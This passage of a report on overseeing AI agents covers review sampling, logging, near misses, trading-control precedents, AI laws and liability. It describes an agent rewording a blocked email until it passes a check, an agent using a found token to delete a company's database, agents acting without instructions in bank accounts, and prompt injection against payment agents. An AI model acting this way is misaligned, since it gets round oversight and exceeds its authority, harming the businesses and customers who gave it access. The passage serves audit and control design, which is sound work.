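| Sample of 1,000 actions | Chance of finding a failure | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| From all 1,000,000 actions | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| From the 8,000 irreversible actions | 66% | 1.0 |
| 900 irreversible and 100 others | 62% | 0.9 |

For the same amount of work, reviewing only irreversible actions is about 80 times as likely to turn up a failure as sampling from all the day's actions. For a 95% chance of finding a failure, reviewers would need to read about 2,500 irreversible actions, or 312,000 drawn from the whole day's work. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise 80%, as Amazon's team did with faulty tasks, the 66% chance falls to 57%.

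Sampling is better for detecting a continuing problem than for finding every case of it. If the same fault causes eight failures a day, the chance of finding at least one within three days is 96%. But on an average day the reviewers find one failure and miss seven, each of which may be a payment that somebody could still recover. They also can't estimate the total precisely from one failure, because one in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with anywhere from 1 to about 42 among the 8,000. When reviewers find a failure, they should therefore search the whole log for similar cases, such as other payments to the same account.

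The company can concentrate the sample further by reviewing all of the largest payments to new accounts and a smaller share of ordinary emails. It should draw the rest of the sample after the day has ended, so that nobody knows in advance which actions reviewers will read. That uncertainty deters employees from approving bad payments. At one review for every eight irreversible actions, an employee who knowingly approved ten bad payments would have a 74% chance of having at least one reviewed. The threat of review does not deter an agent, whose behaviour changes only if somebody uses the findings to change its model, instructions or permissions.

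This approach relies on the labels being correct. Suppose 500 of the other 992,000 actions are edits to the payment settings file that deploys automatically, and the inventory still lists them as reversible. Reviewers could read every action labelled irreversible and never see one of these edits. They therefore still need to review a random sample of the other actions. Moving 100 of the 1,000 reviews to this sample lowers the chance of finding at least one of the eight failures only from 66% to 62%.

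Those 100 reviews have about a 5% chance each day of including one of the 500 edits, so it would take 60 days to reach a 95% chance. The reviewer would then only need to notice that the edit's label is wrong, even if the edit itself didn't go wrong. The company could speed this up by sampling by tool. If it has 50 tools, it could review two calls from each with the same 100 reviews, and a tool with the wrong label would come up on the first day. This would still be likely to miss a label that is wrong for only some of a tool's calls, such as edits to one file, so it makes sense to split the reviews between the two methods.

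### Near misses

A near miss is a dangerous action that caused no harm, either because a check blocked it or by luck. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than accidents. If the company's checks miss 17% of dangerous actions and eight got through, the agents attempted about 47 and the checks blocked about 39. The blocked actions are already in the log, though mixed with false alarms.

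Many logs leave out blocked actions and retries. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed a real problem or found wording that got past the check. The log should therefore include blocked actions, retries and the differences between attempts.

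Near misses are harder to find when only luck prevented harm. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested twelve models against planted attacks and scored separately whether harm occurred and whether the agent recognised the attack. Agents that avoided harm had often failed to recognise the attack. For example, an invoice agent might accept a forged account number and fail to pay only because the bank's system was down. A review of completed payments would miss this.

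Blocked actions give a biased picture of the failures that get through, because a check blocks only what it can detect. Even if 30 of the 39 blocked actions were payments to unknown accounts, the eight failures could be something else. The company should use near misses to find weaknesses in its agents, but it should rely on sampling to find weaknesses in its checks.

### Storage, privacy and access

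Basic log entries take up little storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests on synthetic events, each entry took 512 bytes and added about 48 microseconds. A million actions a day would therefore need roughly 190 gigabytes a year. Sending a hash for every 100 entries to a low-cost public blockchain would cost about $23 a day at the fees they assumed. They consider the blockchain worthwhile mainly when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed on whom to trust. For internal audits, they recommend a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

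The material the agent read takes up the most storage. If each action involved 50 kilobytes of emails and documents, the company would store 18 terabytes a year. It could avoid much of this by storing each document once and referring to it by its hash. Keeping a second record to check the first would take more space. Dai and colleagues' second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although they calculate that 1.08 times would be enough. Deleting the details of routine actions early would also save space, but an action wrongly labelled as routine would then be difficult to investigate.

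A complete log also attracts thieves, because it brings together bank details, private messages and sometimes passwords. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's contents with a separate key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. The other entries stay private unless someone obtains the key for the whole batch, which decrypts all of them. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents after a set period but keeps the hashes and decisions. Auditors can still verify the chain and see that someone approved a payment, but nobody can recover the personal details.

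Access to the log should depend on a person's role. The team that runs the agents needs to search it to fix faults, but shouldn't be able to change it. Reviewers should come from outside that team and see the full path for the actions in their sample. Ezell and colleagues distinguish incident reports from the fuller records that developers and deployers should keep for investigators who request them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent researchers controlled access.

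Splitting a log among reviewers protects privacy but can hide a harmful combination of permitted actions. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI system's reasoning among many auditors so that none of them can reconstruct the whole. If the invoice company divided its agents' paths this way, one reviewer might see a permitted database query and another a permitted email, and neither would know that the email contained every supplier's bank details.

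## Laws, standards and the precedent of financial controls

The invoice company has so far chosen its own limits, approvals and logs. Regulators in the United States and the European Union require stockbrokers to check each order before it reaches the market, even though brokers' computers send orders faster than a person could review them. Most AI laws instead regulate the developers of large models or the purposes for which companies use AI.

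### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades and lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an abandoned function that was still on the missed server. Power Peg originally relied on a counter to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested Power Peg.

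When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg traded without stopping. Knight turned 212 small orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have let most trades through. A check on each $3.33 call would have missed the accounting agent's loop in the same way.

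Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short. At the average pace of that buildup, it would have passed the limit in under a second. Staff could see the positions growing, but their screen didn't show position limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

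Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An engineer who rewrites a misbehaving agent's instructions while it keeps working also risks making the fault worse.

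### What trading rules require

The US Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, was already in force. Its text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the EU's more detailed rules.

| | US Market Access Rule | EU algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before a trade | Reject orders that would exceed total credit or capital limits, break price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates | Block orders that exceed limits on price, value, volume or number of messages; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
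| Means of halting | No explicit kill switch | The firm must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Responsibility | The broker controls the financial limits; its chief executive certifies the controls every year | A designated person authorises each deployment; the firm can trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client |

The EU limit on repeated executions targets faults like Power Peg. Once a strategy reaches the limit, it stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. The kill switch does less because it cancels only unexecuted orders. It could have stopped Knight's losses from growing but could not have undone the trades already made.

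Both sets of rules also cover firms that let clients trade through their systems. In the EU, such a firm must run every client's orders through its own checks, even if the client has checks too, and only the firm may change the limits.

The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, explains how to apply these rules in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader but let them continue, from hard blocks, which a trader must not be able to override alone or avoid by splitting an order into smaller ones. Firms should therefore apply limits to the original order as well as to its parts. ESMA also counts trading as algorithmic if a computer chose an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a person approves each order. A firm using another company's algorithm remains responsible for following the rules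 and must be able to suspend the algorithm without that company's consent.

A rule does not ensure that a firm's controls work. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the Market Access Rule, but it had mostly listed existing controls and never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was about 2.6% of Knight's trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls. ESMA reports that a 2024 review found pre-trade controls at most EU firms, though they were not always robust.

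### Dual authorisation of payments

Companies have long used a similar control for payments. Under dual authorisation, one employee enters a payment and a second, with a separate login, approves it before the bank releases the money. The bank's software prevents the first employee from approving their own entry, so no employee can send money alone, whether by mistake or on purpose.

An agent could take the first role. The invoice agent would enter the $40,000 payment, and an employee would release it using a login that the agent can't reach. If the agent could find that login, as the PocketOS agent found an access token, it could also release the payment. A second agent may not be an adequate replacement for the employee, because two agents running on the same model may make the same mistake.

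Two approvers can also miss the same forgeries. If each misses 20% of forged invoices, and 15% of forged invoices are good enough to fool anyone who reads them, the two together will still miss at least 15%. The second approver would help more by checking different evidence, for example by phoning the supplier.

The EU trading rules have a similar requirement for exceptions. If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The exception must be temporary and cover one specific trade. The invoice company could use the same procedure when it needs to exceed a payment cap.

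### Where the comparison with trading fails

Trades are unusually easy to check. An order to buy shares has a few standard fields, such as the security, quantity and price, and a broker can compare the price with the current market. There is no equivalent benchmark for checking whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine, or how many customer records an email should contain.

Brokers also control the point through which their clients' orders pass, whereas an agent may be able to delete the same data through a web interface, a typed command or a change to a storage setting, and a check on one route doesn't cover the others. A trader can usually close an unwanted position by making the opposite trade, which cost Knight roughly $460 million, but no equivalent action can reverse the leak of a price list.

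The comparison with financial controls works best for payments and paid computing, where each action has a monetary value that can be added to a running total. For data exports and deletions, a company can limit the number of records instead. Neither kind of limit would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which took one valid request.

Even in that case, it would help to put the check where the trading rules require it. Railway, which hosted the database, was like a broker whose clients trade through its systems. It could have refused to delete any live storage volume until a second account approved, whatever token the request carried. Railway would not have needed to know whether the request came from a person, a script or an agent.

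### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, including those that help identify risks and monitor their operation. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

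These rules place fewer requirements on individual actions than the trading rules do. Article 12 doesn't require logs to record a payment's amount, recipient or approver. Article 14 generally requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each action beforehand. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The Act generally forbids acting on such a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, a form of dual authorisation.

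None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The invoice agent would probably not be covered even then. The stand-alone high-risk category depends on what a system is for, and the National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among its areas. An agent that pays a supplier €5 million would normally fall outside the category, even though one that decides whether a person can have a €500 loan would normally be included. ESMA notes that AI used in algorithmic trading is also currently outside the category, although the EU reviews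 the list annually.

Draft guidelines may clarify which systems count as high-risk. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission published them in May 2026, and that they are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. The Act also has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether those rules apply, and that if they do, the developer must consider the risks of using the model in agents. It describes its views on agents as preliminary.

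### Singapore's framework and American incident reports

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closer to governing single actions. It advises organisations to limit which tools and data an agent can reach, to make particular people accountable for the agent, and to require a person's approval at important points, including before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. The framework is voluntary, but existing laws still apply to what a company's agents do.

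California's SB 53 is binding, but it applies to developers of the largest AI models and concerns much larger disasters. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, generally within 15 days. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
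- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

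A wrongful transfer of $40,000 would therefore not have to be reported, nor would the deletion of PocketOS's database. Even a mistaken transfer of $2 billion might not count, because the law's theft category covers conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, and an honest mistake is not theft. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 was well above $1 billion, but people directed it. In any case, the developer of a large model would have had the duty to report, not the exchange.

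New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets a $1 billion threshold for property damage, so it would exclude the same transfer and deletion. Neither law was written to count ordinary agent failures, and they will do little to fill the gap in incident data because a company like the one with the $50,000 accounting loop can still stay anonymous.

### Banks and their customers' agents

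Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major American banks were finding outside agents they had never approved in customers' accounts. In autumn 2026, the banks had to decide what to do about these agents. In most cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. Some agents contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions from the customer.

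According to Mills' sources, Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. Most banks had allowed or were moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money. The banks made these decisions themselves, and Mills describes no order or new rule from a banking supervisor.

Most of Mills' sources are unnamed, and the extent of the problem is unclear. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, an opinion column about the report, acknowledges that there are no confirmed widespread cases of agents emptying savings accounts. Banks have a commercial interest in keeping other companies' assistants away from their customers, so their warnings are not neutral evidence.

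Read-only access is a sensible first limit because it prevents agents from making irreversible payments, but it doesn't stop an agent from copying a customer's transaction records and sending them elsewhere. It also works only if agents use the access the bank set up for them. An agent with the customer's password can log in as the customer instead, and Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity.

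In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, authorise their actions and link those actions to a responsible person. NIST also began a wider initiative on standards for agents that month. If each agent had its own identity, a bank could let a customer's agent pay existing billers up to $200 and require the customer to approve anything else. But NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and an identity scheme can't help if customers keep sharing their passwords.

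Until then, a bank can apply limits that don't depend on who is acting. For example, it could delay the first payment to a new account, whether an agent, a thief or the customer makes it.

### Who bears the loss

Being responsible for following a rule is different from paying for a loss. Knight Capital had to follow the rules and cover its own losses, but its trades moved share prices, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have. When an agent exceeds its authority, the loss usually falls first on the person or company that gave it access, who must try to recover the money from someone else.

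Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, is the main law for US business payments. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even from an unauthorised payment. One exception is when the customer can prove that the thief did not get access through anyone or anything the customer controlled. The invoice company gave its agent access to the bank, so it would probably bear the $40,000 loss unless it could recover the money from the recipient or the agent's supplier. Its claim against the supplier would depend largely on their contract, and software contracts often limit liability.

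Consumers have more protection under the federal rule Regulation E, which limits their losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card promptly. But the rule generally excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. The rule predates AI agents, and it is unclear how it applies to an agent that ignores its instructions. A bank could argue that the customer willingly handed over the password, and the customer could reply that software is not a "person" and that nobody authorised the transfer.

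Prompt injection makes this even harder. Regulation E's official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. A thief who uses prompt injection deceives the agent that holds the password, without ever obtaining the password. A signed payment mandate could show what the customer had approved, but it would not determine who pays.

Product liability offers little help to businesses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers destroyed or corrupted data, but not data used for professional purposes, so a European company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on contracts or other national law.

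The PocketOS case also shows how hard it can be to divide a loss fairly. PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it. Railway gave the token too much power and kept the backups with the data. Cursor supplied the agent, and Anthropic supplied its model. Any of them might have prevented the deletion, but Railway could probably have done so most easily, since one change to its interface would have protected all its customers. If Railway bears none of the loss, it has less reason to make that change.

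### Rules for actions or for models

The main argument for rules that apply to actions is that the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of authority: assisting, recommending, acting with approval and acting alone. An agent that summarises a loan application leaves the decision to a person. If the same agent can refuse the loan, the bank must be able to explain and reconstruct the refusal later. Han argues that companies should keep more evidence as they delegate more authority.

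Action rules also cover small models, which can delete a database just as large ones can. SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so an agent running on a small open model could fall outside it. A rule requiring two approvals for every transfer above a certain amount would apply to any model, and wouldn't need rewriting when a better one appeared.

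Such rules are harder to write for actions less standard than trades. A law could define "a transfer above $10,000" fairly easily, but "a harmful configuration change" would be much harder to define. Companies could evade the rules by splitting one action into several, as traders split orders, or by assembling a forbidden result from permitted steps. Broad definitions would again require so many approvals that people stop reading them. Some dangers, such as a model explaining how to make a weapon, involve no tool call, and only rules for models or their developers can address those.

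Rules for models are also better suited to faults that affect many companies at once. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model and each caps its agents' payments to new accounts at $40,000 a day. If a new version of the model fails to detect a common type of forgery, losses could reach $400 million in a day without any company exceeding its cap. Each company would see only its own loss, but the developer could withdraw the new version for everyone.

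For payments, deletions and exports, the case for action rules is stronger than the case for model rules. The bank or host that carries out the request can enforce action rules where the loss happens, without having to understand the model. Legislators could start with large transfers and the deletion of live data, which are easier to define than most other actions, and use model rules for shared faults and dangerous knowledge.

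Action rules would still have to account for model changes. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold for a loan. Han recommends that companies renew an agent's authority whenever there is a material change to its model, its surrounding software or the evidence they keep. The EU's trading rules already require firms to set limits on the number and value of orders before they deploy an algorithm. The invoice company could similarly lower its payment caps after each model update, then raise them as the new version builds up a record.
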